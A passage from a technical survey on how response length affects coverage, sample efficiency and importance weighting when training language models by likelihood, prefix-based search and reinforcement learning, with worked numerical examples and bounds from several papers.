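This replaces length with something like the number of positions where the next token is uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that about half of the positions had almost no entropy in their measurements on Qwen3-8B, which suggests that this number is well below H in mathematical text. But if longer responses contain uncertain positions in the same proportion, σ² still grows in proportion to H, and so does the amount of training data needed for a given level of coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that high-dimensional models cannot avoid this in the worst case. Linear growth in training data is still far slower than the exponential growth in draws that the KL argument predicts.

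### The experiment on graphs

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length by training small GPT-2-style transformers to find paths through graphs. The prompt lists a graph's edges, a starting node and a destination, and the response lists the nodes of a path, one per token. H layers of four nodes each separate the start from the destination, with H set to 8, 16 or 24. Only some nodes in each layer lead onward.

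In 94% of the graphs, each layer has one usable node, so there is one valid path. In another 5%, half of the layers have two, and the path in the training data follows a rule that depends on whether the node numbers across the whole graph are odd or even. The models could not learn this rule from 512,000 examples. In the remaining 1%, four layers have two usable nodes, and the path in the training data includes one of them at random. By the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to H, while the coverage profile at N = 16 did not vary with H.

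The researchers designed the task to produce this contrast. If a model guesses evenly between the two nodes in the hard 5% of graphs, the ratio for the correct response is 2^(H/2), which is 16, 256 and 4,096 at the three lengths. A response with any of these ratios counts as uncovered at N = 16, so the uncovered share stays at 5% while the KL divergence grows with H. The experiment confirms that the mechanism occurs in trained transformers, but its longest responses have only 26 tokens, and it doesn't show that errors on real text are concentrated in a fixed share of prompts. If every prompt involved more unlearnable choices as responses got longer, coverage would fall with length.

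### The effect of the optimizer

The guarantees above apply to the model that maximizes the likelihood exactly. In practice, developers use some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters after each response or small batch, often in a single pass over the data. Chen and colleagues show that plain SGD can bring length back. For autoregressive linear models trained on one response at a time, they construct cases where σ² is at most 1 and yet, after T steps with any constant step size, the uncovered share is with probability at least one half no less than a constant times

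H / (T · log N)

or a constant, if that is smaller. The number of training steps must therefore grow in proportion to H.

This happens because the gradient for a response is a sum over its tokens, and the size of that sum varies by prompt. On some prompts the terms point in the same direction, so the sum grows with H, and the step size must be at most on the order of 1/(HB) to prevent overshooting. On other prompts the gradient is small, so learning at that step size takes on the order of H updates. Averaging the loss over tokens instead of summing it does not help if all responses have the same length, because this only rescales the step size.

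Dividing each update by the size of the gradient fixes the problem. With batches of m responses, the bound on the average uncovered share over T steps becomes, up to a constant,

√(σ² / (T · log N)) + B²/T + B/(m · log N)

which does not contain H. Batches are necessary because normalizing the gradient of a single response biases the average direction of the updates. The method also needs more data than exact maximum likelihood to reach very low error, on the order of 1/ε³ responses instead of 1/ε² for an uncovered share of ε.

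Adam is more commonly used to train language models than plain SGD, and it also rescales gradients, though separately for each parameter. Chen and colleagues speculate that Adam has a similar benefit but do not prove it. They trained their graph models with Adam, so the flat coverage in that experiment doesn't show how plain SGD affects coverage.

They also analyze a method that removes the dependence on length even from the KL divergence. The model takes a gradient step after each token it generates and resets its parameters before the next prompt. The resulting distribution lies outside the original class, so the H/(4n) lower bound doesn't apply. In the example with two prompts, the first few tokens of a response to the rare prompt indicate whether θ is positive or negative, and a model that adapts to them can predict the rest much better.

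### When no available model matches the data

The most doubtful premise is that the class contains π_D, because no network reproduces human text exactly. Suppose the class contains only two models, both imperfect. Model A matches the data on 99.9% of prompts but has a KL divergence of 1.1 nats per token on the rest. Model B has a divergence of 0.001 nats per token on every prompt, from small independent errors. B has the lower average, so next-token training with enough data selects B at any response length.

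| Response length | KL of A (nats) | KL of B (nats) | Cov₁₀₀₀ of A | Cov₁₀₀₀ of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.0015% |
| 10,000 tokens | 11 | 10 | 0.1% | 76% |

At 1,000 tokens, B is a good choice with 1,000 draws. At 10,000 tokens, it leaves about three quarters of the responses uncovered, and A would be far better. The one-sided likelihood argument no longer helps, because π_D is not among the candidates and B only needs a higher likelihood than A to be chosen.

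Chen and colleagues prove that such mistakes can persist with any amount of data. In their example, one of two models stays within a small constant factor of π_D on every response, but at least a quarter of the time maximum likelihood picks the other model, which leaves a share of responses on the order of 1/log N uncovered. They prove a better guarantee for convex classes, such as mixtures of fixed models, which depends on the coverage profile of the model with the lowest KL divergence. Neural networks don't generally form a convex class.

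Two other papers appear to disagree about how errors grow in this setting. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, find that next-token prediction can amplify errors as sequences get longer. Avoiding this amplification is possible in principle, but they prove a limit on how much efficient algorithms can reduce it. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, attribute the amplification to measuring error by squared Hellinger distance. They show that the trained model's KL divergence is at most the lowest in the class times a constant that doesn't depend on sequence length, plus an estimation error proportional to H/n.

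Models A and B show how both can be right. Training chose B, which has the lower KL divergence. But at 1,000 tokens, the squared Hellinger distance between the data and the model is at most 0.001 for A and about 0.22 for B, so B is over 200 times worse by that measure. The result of Xu and colleagues offers limited reassurance about coverage, because the lowest KL divergence in the class is a sum over tokens, and that sum grows with H if every model has some error at most positions.

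A second graph experiment shows the same conflict during training. Chen and colleagues mixed two kinds of graph, 90% of one and 10% of the other. The two kinds called for opposite choices, but the model could not tell them apart. The KL divergence fell throughout training, while coverage improved at first and then got worse. An idealized calculation shows why. A model that assigns probability 0.5 to each of the two paths has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and no ratio above 2. Matching the 90/10 mixture lowers the divergence to 0.33 nats but gives the rarer kind a ratio of 10, so Cov₅ rises from 0 to 10%.

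They therefore suggest choosing between saved versions of a model by a tournament. The tournament compares each version with every rival, counting the held-out responses to which the rival gives at least N times the probability that the version does. The winner is the version whose highest count is lowest. In the experiment, this selected versions that did better under repeated sampling than the one with the lowest KL divergence. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the fine-tuning that precedes reinforcement learning. It drops training sequences that the model already fits, so that learning concentrates on the ones it models poorly.

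Some evidence from language models suggests that an imperfect match compounds with length, although it concerns accuracy, not coverage. *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026) replaced some of a model's layers with approximations and compared its accuracy with the original's. Before further training to repair the damage, the modified model lost 3% of the original's accuracy on GSM8K, where responses averaged about 1,500 tokens, and 41% on AIME problems, where they averaged about 16,000. A constant failure rate of 2 to 4 per 100,000 tokens roughly fits both losses, but AIME problems are also much harder, so length may not explain the whole difference. If the loss is the same for every problem, a 41% loss means that a correct answer takes only about 1.7 times as many draws. At 4 failures per 100,000 tokens, however, it would take about 55 times as many draws for responses of 100,000 tokens.

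### Good average coverage can miss the task

Covering the training data helps only if the data contain good responses to the task. Suppose that on every prompt, a fraction p of the responses in π_D succeed, and let the target be π_D restricted to the successful ones. The target's uncovered share at N is at most 1/p times the uncovered share of π_D at pN. With p = 10%, an uncovered share of 1% can become 10%. If only one response in 10,000 succeeds, the bound is useless unless the uncovered share of π_D is well below 0.01%.

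The coverage profile is also an average over prompts, and Chen and colleagues assume that the later task uses the same mix of prompts as training. The uncovered responses may belong mostly to the prompts a developer cares about. In the first graph experiment, coverage looks equally good at every length because the hard graphs are always 5% of the total. A model that guesses evenly on those hard graphs needs an average of 16 draws to find the correct path when the graph has 8 layers, 256 when it has 16 and 4,096 when it has 24.

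## Searching from partial responses instead of sampling whole ones

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability 1/2. A whole response is right with probability 2⁻²⁰, so finding one takes about a million tries on average, or 21 million step draws if every response runs to the end. If a checker judges each step as soon as the model writes it, the model can redraw that step until it passes. Each step then takes two draws on average, so the whole task takes about 40 draws. The success-conditioned policy has a density ratio of 2 at every step. The expected number of draws in the step-by-step search is the sum of these ratios, while the expected number of tries when sampling whole responses is their product.

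The saving requires both a way to restart from a prefix and a signal about partial responses. If the model can't restart from a prefix, the checker is only useful for ending failed attempts early. Every new attempt begins at step one, so the model needs 20 right steps in a row, which takes about 2.1 million draws on average. That is a tenth of the original number of draws, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

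Restarting helps little without the checker. If the model judges a first step by completing it many times and looking at the final results, it needs about half as many completions as solving the task by brute force. That many are needed because a correct first step leads to success only once in 524,288 completions on average, and a wrong one never does.

### Lower bounds for whole responses and fixed data

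As the first section described, Foster and colleagues proved that a learner may have to draw many responses even when few labels suffice. Their exact bound applies even if the algorithm may sample from the whole family of policies defined by the d features, not just from the reference model. If rewards differ by at most 1, any algorithm that labels fewer than an eighth of all possible responses needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

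min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}

model calls, where C is an upper limit on the sequence coverage coefficient of the KL-regularized optimum.

In this construction, a policy is likely to produce the hidden good response only if its weights point in almost exactly the right direction. The algorithm can try out directions, whose number grows exponentially with d, or draw about C responses from the reference model to find the hidden one. Once d exceeds 1/β³, trying directions is never the fastest option. For β = 0.05, that threshold is 8,000 features, and above it the bound is the smaller of C and about 22,000.

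A better training objective doesn't avoid the problem. The first section described XPO's running time as unknown, but a later theorem in the same paper gives a conditional answer. If certain logic problems take exponential time even for randomized algorithms, as is commonly conjectured, then no method that explores only with policies from this family can keep both the number of labels and the running time polynomial, even if the running time may also grow polynomially with exp(1/β). This limit applies to XPO but not to SpannerSampling, which filters samples from the reference model and so explores with a distribution outside the family.

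These theorems treat a response as a single action, so they don't rule out savings from working with prefixes. But seeing the individual steps isn't enough if the learner can't act on what it sees. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that receive data from one fixed policy, called the logging policy, in an unfamiliar environment with S states and A actions. Even with the best logging policy that anyone could choose in advance, finding a policy within ε of the optimum with probability 1 − δ takes, in the worst case, at least on the order of

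A^min(S−1, H) · log(1/δ) / ε²

episodes of H steps each.

The proof adapts the classic combination lock problem, in which the learner must choose the right action at every step to reach the reward. A logging policy that doesn't know the combination can do no better than choose uniformly. With two actions and 100 steps, it reaches the reward on average once in 2¹⁰⁰ episodes. An active learner needs only about 200 episodes if each right action leads to a recognizable new state, because it can repeat the actions that have worked so far and try a new one at the next step. The new state replaces the checker, and the learner repeats known actions instead of restarting partway through.

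Xiao and colleagues show that the number of samples needed is still exponential in the worst case, even if the logging policy is already within 2ε of the optimum and the goal is only to halve that gap. The number becomes polynomial if the learner can request data for any state and action.

The bound is too pessimistic for most text, because a pretrained model predicts it much better than a uniform policy does. For non-uniform logging policies, Xiao and colleagues replace the power of A with the largest product of 1/π_log(a | s) over a set of states, where π_log is the logging policy. For a path through those states, this product is the sequence ratio of a target policy that always follows the path. A pretrained model can keep the product small by giving the right tokens high probability.

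### Replacing the sequence ratio with a token ratio

Foster and colleagues also analyze algorithms that can restart from prefixes. Under an assumption about the form of the optimal policy, their cost depends on

C_cond = max over positions, prompts, prefixes s and tokens a of π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)

This is the largest per-token ratio. Unlike the step coverage coefficient, it leaves out how much more often the target reaches the prefix, so it can stay at or below 2 even when the sequence coverage coefficient is at least 2^H.

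The assumption is that the KL-regularized optimum π* has the form

π_θ(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(⟨θ_h, φ_h(s, a)⟩ / β)

Here φ_h(s, a) is a list of d features of the prefix and the next token, θ_h is a list of d weights for position h, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the features weighted by θ_h. Each feature list has norm at most 1, and each θ_h comes from a convex set whose members have norm at most B. The algorithm can draw next tokens from π_ref after any prefix it chooses, observe their features and request rewards for complete responses.

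Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm returns a policy whose regularized objective is within ε of the optimum. The number of reward labels is at most polynomial in d, H, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The number of next-token draws is at most polynomial in C_cond and the number of labels.

The algorithm learns a policy for the last position first and works backwards. Once it has a good policy for the later positions, it can complete a shorter prefix and use the final reward to estimate the prefix's value. It does this only for a small set of prefixes whose features represent the others.

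The partial signal comes from the assumption about π*. The per-token ratio of π* depends on how much the token changes the soft value. So if π* is in this family, the soft value is a weighted sum of the features, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the latest token. A few measured values then determine the rest. In the earlier password example, the soft value rises only along the prefix of the password. No short list of features can express this for every possible password, so the theorem doesn't give a quick way to find the password.

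Foster and colleagues show that π* may not have the form the assumption requires, even if the reward is a sum of the same features with fixed weights. The soft value depends on an average over all continuations, which can be complicated. When π* lacks the required form, their guarantee again depends on the sequence coverage coefficient.

They describe the result as a proof of concept because its polynomials are much larger than those for SpannerSampling. The result also applies when each action is a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof, but C_cond is then the largest ratio for a whole piece. A piece of 50 tokens with a ratio of 1.2 each has a ratio of about 9,100.

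### Sequential Monte Carlo with approximate values

Scores for partial responses often come from a learned model. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses these scores to develop many partial responses at once. Its target distribution gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · φ(y), where φ is now a positive score for the complete response. Setting φ = exp(r/β) makes this target the KL-regularized optimum.

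The ideal value V*(s) of a prefix s is the average of φ over the reference model's continuations. SMC uses an approximation V̂, which equals φ for complete responses. It starts with N partial responses, called particles, and repeats three operations:

1. It gives each particle a weight equal to V̂ of its current prefix divided by V̂ of the prefix one step earlier.
2. It draws N particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights.
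3. It extends each of them by one step, drawn from the reference model.

After the last step, it weights and redraws the particles once more and returns one of them at random.

In the 20-step example with a perfect checker, about half of the particles make a mistake at each step, and copies of the others replace them. With 10 particles, the search fails only if all 10 make a mistake at the same step. The chance of this is 1/1,024 per step, or about 2% over 20 steps. The search uses 200 step draws, five times as many as redrawing one step at a time, but it also works with graded scores.

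The intermediate values cancel, so the weights along a response multiply to φ(y), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. With enough particles, the output therefore matches the target no matter how inaccurate V̂ is at intermediate prefixes, but V̂ does affect how many particles are needed.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the quality of V̂ by its Bellman error, written ε in this subsection. The ideal value of a prefix is proportional to the average value after the reference model adds one more step. When V̂ replaces the ideal value, the two sides of this relation differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε at every prefix. Zhu and Lu also assume that a single step changes V̂ by at most a factor of L.

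Two proven lower bounds apply to algorithms that can extend any prefix using the reference model and look up its value, but can return only responses they have explored. Their output distribution must be within total variation distance 1/3 of the target, meaning that no event's probability is off by more than 1/3. For responses of T steps, the computation required in the worst case is at least on the order of L^(2T/3) if V̂ satisfies only the limit on single-step changes. If the Bellman error is also at most ε, it is at least on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3). With L = 2 and T = 30, the first bound exceeds a million.

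### How value errors compound

An imperfect checker shows where the factor of 1 + ε per step comes from. Suppose half of the model's steps are right, and the checker approves every right step and a fraction ε of the wrong ones. An approved step is then right with probability 1/(1 + ε), and all T approved steps are right with probability (1 + ε)^(−T). With ε = 1/T, this probability is about 1/e, or 37%, so finding a completely right response takes around three attempts. With ε = 0.1 and T = 1,000, it takes about 2.5 × 10⁴¹ attempts.

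Errors in SMC's value estimates compound in the same way. A prefix's score V̂ can be 1 + ε times the average score one step later, which can be 1 + ε times the average score after another step, and so on. With k steps left, V̂ can therefore be too high or too low by a factor of (1 + ε)^k. If it is too high for bad prefixes and too low for good ones, the good ones get too few particles and may disappear before the final score can correct the mistake.

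Zhu and Lu prove that SMC comes within a total variation distance of δ from the target if the number of particles is at least

L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

If ε is at most 1/T, the exponential factor is at most e⁶, or about 400, at any length. The total computation then grows only in proportion to L⁶T²/δ. The table shows the effect of the Bellman error at 1,000 steps, with L = 2 and δ = 0.1.

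| Bellman error ε | (1 + ε)^T | Lower bound, up to a constant | Particles that suffice for SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| 0.01 | 21,000 | 760 | 2.6 × 10³¹ |
| 0.1 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁵³ |

Even in the first row, running 130 million particles for 1,000 steps each would take far too much computation. The gap between the last two columns is so large that the theory is little help in estimating how many particles are actually needed. It shows that the amount of computation can be polynomial when errors shrink in proportion to 1/T, and that a fixed error at every step is not enough in the worst case.

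A method that requires less computation builds a single response, choosing each next step with probability proportional to its reference probability times V̂ and never reconsidering a step. Zhu and Lu show that the total variation distance between this method's output distribution and the target is at most 2Tε. To reduce the error, they generate further complete responses in a similar way and use the Metropolis–Hastings rule to decide whether each replaces the current one. For ε on the order of 1/T, the computation required is about LT³, apart from logarithmic factors. It grows only with log(1/δ), whereas the bound for SMC grows with 1/δ.

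Treating sentences as steps makes the condition on ε easier to meet. A response of 50 sentences allows a Bellman error of about 2%, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 tokens. However, a sentence can change the chance of success much more than a token, so L may be larger, and the SMC bound depends on L⁶. The condition must also hold for every prefix, including those the search would almost never visit. A learned scorer probably violates it somewhere, but that may do little harm if the worst errors are on rare prefixes.

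### Restarting from a known solution

A known complete solution can replace the checker. In the 20-step example, the model starts from the solution's first 19 steps and gets the last step right half the time. After learning that step, it starts from the first 18, and again about half of its attempts succeed. If one success is enough to learn a step, the model can work back to the beginning in about 40 attempts. At each stage, the next step is the only one it hasn't learned, so the final result shows whether that step was right.

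In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a version of this idea called PrefixRL. They selected 1,000 mathematics problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed to solve in 512 attempts each, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution per problem. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and trained the model to continue from the resulting prefixes, as well as from the original problem. They did not train the model on the prefix tokens.

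PrefixRL reached the same training reward with about half the computation of the strongest alternative, which fine-tuned the model on the same solutions before reinforcement learning. This comparison includes the computation used to find the solutions. With equal computation, accuracy on the original problems was 45 percentage points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B. On AIME 2025, which wasn't part of the training data, Llama's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Standard reinforcement learning improved slowly, even with 64 samples per problem instead of 8.

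Setlur and colleagues also prove that, for some reward and reference model, PrefixRL outperforms standard reinforcement learning by at least 1 − Mn · e^(−H) after M updates with n completions each, as long as Mn is far below e^H. Since rewards are at most 1, this is nearly the largest gap possible. In this case, standard training almost never finds a success, while PrefixRL can learn the right actions from last to first.

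For PrefixRL in general, their bound on the shortfall is, up to a constant,

√(KL(μ ‖ π_ref) / M) + √(log(M|F|/δ) / n)

Here μ is a policy that reproduces the known solutions, and |F| is the number of candidate value functions. The theorem assumes that μ writes the recorded solution with certainty, so its KL divergence from the reference model is the negative log of that solution's probability under the reference model. For a typical response of 1,000 tokens, this is at least 134 nats at the entropy that Wang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B. The number of updates needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to length, which is far slower than exponential growth. Setlur and colleagues say the divergence is on the order of log(10⁶), or about 14 nats, if the reference model finds each solution within a million attempts, but that figure fits the success-conditioned policy rather than the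 μ in the theorem.

The theory doesn't explain one of the main results. Training only on problems with prefixes also improved accuracy on the original problems, even though the model never practiced writing the beginning of a solution. The improvement took longer when all the prefixes were very long. The researchers think the model's internal representations are shared between the two versions of a problem, so learning to finish a solution also changes how the model begins one.

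Prefixes help only if they contain the difficult part. In five problems that Setlur and colleagues examined, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, then rose sharply. If the model writes that idea once in 10,000 attempts, it will still need about 10,000 attempts to write it from a prefix that ends just before it. Restarting from prefixes can split a product of many ratios into smaller products, but it can't reduce a large ratio at a single step.

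Training from partial solutions requires choosing how much of each solution to reveal. The AdaBack method, from *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), adjusts this amount separately for each problem, using a threshold on the model's reward. R3, an older method, trains on a mixture of starting points instead. AdaBack helps mainly when successes are rare, and its benefit is limited when the model already receives a useful signal.

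### Dividing the ratio between training rounds

Training in several rounds can also split a large ratio into smaller ones, even if every response starts from the beginning. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the ratio of the KL-regularized optimum to π_ref can reach e¹⁰. Developers could approach this optimum in ten rounds, with the policy after round k proportional to π_ref · exp(k · r). Each policy's ratio to the previous one is at most e, or about 2.7, so no round requires a large change if the model matches each intermediate policy.

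*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect for DPO. In its version, the current model writes pairs of responses, labelers compare them, and the model trains on the results before writing the next batch. The policies are again reference models reweighted by a list of features. The coverage coefficient measures how well the current model's responses reveal differences in the features that matter under the target. If the current weights are within a distance r of the target's, this coefficient is at most e^(2r). That limit is about 22,000 at a distance of 5, 148 at 2.5, and 12 at 1.25.

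Each batch therefore makes the next one more informative. Let C be the coverage coefficient at the initial distance R, and let ε now be the allowed error in the weights. Suppose β is on the order of 1/R and the number of features is moderate. Training only on pairs from the initial model then takes at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. Repeated rounds take on the order of R²/ε² or C · log(R/ε) comparisons, whichever is larger, apart from logarithmic factors. With R = 10, C = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, repeated rounds take about 10⁶ comparisons instead of 10⁸.

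With repeated rounds, the number of comparisons still depends on C but no longer scales with the product of C and 1/ε². The first batch needs about C comparisons, because it comes from the initial model and has to provide some information about the target. If coverage improves quickly enough as the distance shrinks, later batches can be smaller, and the total is roughly the first batch plus a final one for precision.

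Kim and colleagues also propose a two-round method whose requirements do not depend on C. Half of its data comes from a distribution designed to cover all the features. The method's independence from C is compatible with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues because the two results assume different kinds of access. The algorithms covered by the lower bound have access to a response only after a model has produced it. Designing the distribution requires the features of every possible response, and long text has too many possible responses to list.

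### When there is no first success

Neither prefix restarts nor repeated rounds help if the model has no partial signal and no successful response to learn from. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model succeeds once in a million attempts. The first of the ten rounds above only has to raise this rate to 2.7 in a million. But a sample of 1,000 responses has a 99.9% chance of containing no success, and such a sample gives no information about which responses to make more likely. Methods like Setlur and colleagues' compare each reward with the average for the same problem. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model doesn't change.

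The rounds would be useful if the score were graded. If the top tenth of responses in each round are better starting points for the next, six rounds could reach a response that originally had a one-in-a-million chance, with about ten draws for each response kept. In the password example, every wrong guess has the same score, so there is no top tenth to select. There is also no known solution to cut into prefixes, and finding one by sampling takes about as many attempts as the sequence coverage coefficient. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) gives the same number of attempts per prompt for fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses.

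Shorter tasks may provide the missing successes. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) examines a model that is competent on short blocks of reasoning but has an exponentially small chance of getting a long chain of blocks right. It studies whether training can use the way blocks combine to extend coverage to the full length without requiring exponential resources. This requires tasks that break into such blocks and a way to check the shorter tasks.

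The first success can also come from earlier training runs or a different model. When Setlur and colleagues trained Llama on prefixes from Qwen3-4B, it did about as well as with its own, and finding the solutions took less computation.

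## Reusing responses sampled from another policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy that sampled a response usually differs slightly from the one being trained. Each per-token ratio is therefore close to 1, but the product over thousands of tokens may not be. Training methods differ in how much of that product they keep. Keeping all of it makes the updates noisy, while leaving factors out changes the objective they optimize.

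### Why the two policies differ

Generating responses is slow, so developers generate a large batch, split it into mini-batches and update the model after each one. By the last mini-batch, the model has changed many times since it generated the responses. Asynchronous systems can increase the difference between the model that generated the responses and the one being trained, because some machines keep generating with old parameters while others train.

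A mismatch can arise even when the parameters are identical. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to differences between the fast programs used to generate text, such as vLLM, and those used for training, such as Megatron. These programs add numbers in different orders and sometimes at different precision, so rounding gives slightly different probabilities.

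The effect can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. In one example from Li and colleagues, a token has probability 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. Its ratio is about 900 or 1/900, depending on which program sampled it.

### Four weights for the same response

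In this section, μ is the policy that generated the responses and π is the policy being trained. Every ratio divides π's probability by μ's, so μ takes the place of the reference model.

The training methods here are policy gradient methods. They raise or lower the log probability of every token in a response in proportion to the response's advantage A, which is its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for the same prompt. If μ wrote the response, the contribution of token h to the update is

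(weight) · A · ∇ log π(y_h | x, y₁, …, y_{h−1})

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The table shows four possible weights for two responses of 1,000 tokens. In the first response, every per-token ratio is 1.01. In the second, token 500 has a ratio of 100 and all others have a ratio of 1.

| Weight on token h | Formula | Ratio of 1.01 throughout | Single ratio of 100 |
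|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence ratio | w = w₁ · … · w_H | about 21,000 at every token | 100 at every token |
| Per-token ratio | w_h | 1.01 at every token | 100 at token 500, 1 elsewhere |
| Prefix ratio | w₁ · … · w_h | 1.01 at the start, 145 at token 500, 21,000 at the end | 1 before token 500, 100 from there on |
| Length-normalized ratio | w^(1/H) | 1.01 at every token | 1.005 at every token |

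PPO and GRPO use the per-token ratio, and GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) uses the length-normalized ratio. All three also clip, ignoring some tokens or responses whose ratio has moved too far from 1. Text returned by a tool adds no factor to products of per-token ratios if the tool behaves the same way under both policies, a condition the next section examines.

### The variance of the sequence ratio

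Weighting by w is importance sampling over whole responses, so the gradient estimate is correct on average but can have high variance. If the steps were independent, each with chi-square divergence χ², the second moment of w would be (1 + χ²)^H, as shown earlier.

How fast this grows depends on how much the policies differ. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao et al., 2025) measured log w for 217,454 responses over a full training run. Its standard deviation was about 0.03 · √H, which is 0.96 nats at 1,000 tokens and 3.0 nats at 10,000. In the first example above, log w is 9.95, about ten times the standard deviation at 1,000 tokens, so that response would be extremely unusual in their run.

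Suppose log w were normally distributed with this spread and the mean that makes the weights average 1. The second moment of the weights would then be about 2.5 at 1,000 tokens and about 10,000 at 10,000 tokens. Dividing the number of responses by the second moment gives the effective sample size, which estimates how many unweighted responses would be equally informative. For a batch of 128 responses, it would be about 51 at 1,000 tokens and much less than one at 10,000. These figures are rough because the assumed distribution can't be exactly right. It requires a mean of about −4.6 nats at 10,000 tokens, whereas Mao and colleagues found a mean close to zero.

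### What per-token weights leave out

Per-token weights avoid the product, but they give the gradient of a different objective. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes this objective as evaluating π's choice of a single token when μ writes everything before and after it. The objective sums the resulting changes in average reward over all positions. Li and colleagues call it the surrogate objective.

The surrogate is accurate when π is close to μ, but it misses gains that come from changing several tokens together. Suppose success requires 1,000 correct steps, and μ gets each one right with probability 0.99. If π raises this probability to 0.9901, the surrogate underestimates the gain in the success rate by about 5%. If π raises the per-step probability to 0.995, the success rate rises from 0.004% to 0.67%, but the surrogate predicts a gain of only 0.02 percentage points, a thirtieth of the true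 gain.

*VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account in terms of the gradient. To first order, per-token weights keep the effect of each token's ratio on that token's own gradient and drop its effect on the gradients of other tokens. For a 1,000-token response, this keeps 1,000 terms and drops 999,000. The approximation is therefore best when responses are short and drift is small.

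An example from Mao and colleagues shows how the dropped terms can matter. Two responses share a prefix, but one ends with a right answer and the other with a wrong one. Suppose π and μ agree on the prefix, but μ was equally likely to write either ending, while π now writes the right one 80% of the time. The sequence ratios are then 1.6 and 0.4. With advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, the sequence-weighted update makes the shared prefix more likely, because π usually finishes it correctly. With per-token weights, every prefix token has a weight of 1, so the two responses' updates to the prefix cancel.

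The prefix ratio corrects for how often π reaches each prefix and chooses the next token. But the final reward is still biased because it depends on a continuation sampled from μ. Removing this bias requires either the remaining ratios or an accurate estimate of the reward that continuations sampled from π would earn. At the last token, the prefix ratio equals the sequence ratio, so it has the same variance.

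### How large the bias can be

Let D_max be the largest KL divergence of π's next-token distribution from μ's, KL(μ ‖ π), at any prefix the model could reach. For rewards between 0 and 1, the classical bound on the surrogate's error is

H · (H − 1) · D_max

The classical bound grows with H² because each position can add to the error, and each earlier step can slightly shift the distribution of prefixes at that position. *FlashREINFORCE* gives a bound of the same order. With H = 4,096 and D_max = 0.0001, the classical bound is 1,677. No policy can improve the average reward by more than 1, so a bound this large gives no useful guarantee.

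On a single response, the weights can differ much more than this polynomial growth suggests. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) bounds the gap between the sequence-weighted and token-weighted gradients by a factor of e^D − 1, where D is the sum of |log w_h| over the response. For the response with a ratio of 1.01 throughout, that factor is about 21,000. The H² bound applies to the average over all responses, where most of these gaps cancel or have very low probability.

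Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds on the average error. The classical proof measures the shift in prefixes by adding up a distance between the policies at each step. They instead add up KL divergences and take one square root at the end, using Pinsker's inequality, which says that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). The shift after h steps then grows with √h instead of h. If D_max is at most 2/H, this gives

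(4/3) · H^(3/2) · D_max

Their second bound uses D_seq, the KL divergence KL(μ ‖ π) for the whole response, to limit the shift at every position:

2H · √(D_max · D_seq)

For the same H and D_max, with D_seq = 0.01, the first bound is 35 and the second is 8.2. The second grows linearly with H only if D_seq stays fixed as responses get longer. If every token had a divergence of 0.0001, D_seq would be 0.41 and the second bound would be 52, which is worse than the first.

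Both bounds are still too large to guarantee that an update helps. The first falls below 1 at 4,096 tokens only if D_max is below about 0.000003. Li and colleagues call their guarantee non-vacuous, but in their ICML abstract they claim only that their method reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds.

### Why the largest token divergence appears

The error at a position depends on how π and μ differ at the prefixes that π reaches. Some of those prefixes may be very rare under μ, so an average over μ's responses gives little information about them. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming the largest divergence at every prefix.

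Li and colleagues show that the average divergence cannot replace the maximum. If the policies have a divergence of 1 nat at a prefix that μ reaches once in a million responses, and agree everywhere else, then D_max is 1 while D_seq is 0.000001. This example doesn't show that the surrogate's error is large, because the surrogate is exact when the policies differ at only one prefix and no two changes can interact.

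A weaker bound needs no maximum at all. By Pinsker's inequality, the true change in average reward is at most √(D_seq/2). Applying the same inequality at each position shows that the surrogate's prediction is at most √(H · D_seq/2). The error therefore cannot exceed

(1 + √H) · √(D_seq/2)

which is 4.6 in the example above. The bounds with D_max become better when the drift is very small, because they shrink in proportion to the divergence and not to its square root. But D_seq has the advantage that developers can estimate it from sampled responses, whereas no sample can show that a limit holds at every possible prefix.

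### Discarding whole responses

Li and colleagues' Trust Region Masking computes the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position in a response. If the largest value exceeds a threshold δ, training ignores the whole response. The other responses keep their per-token weights.

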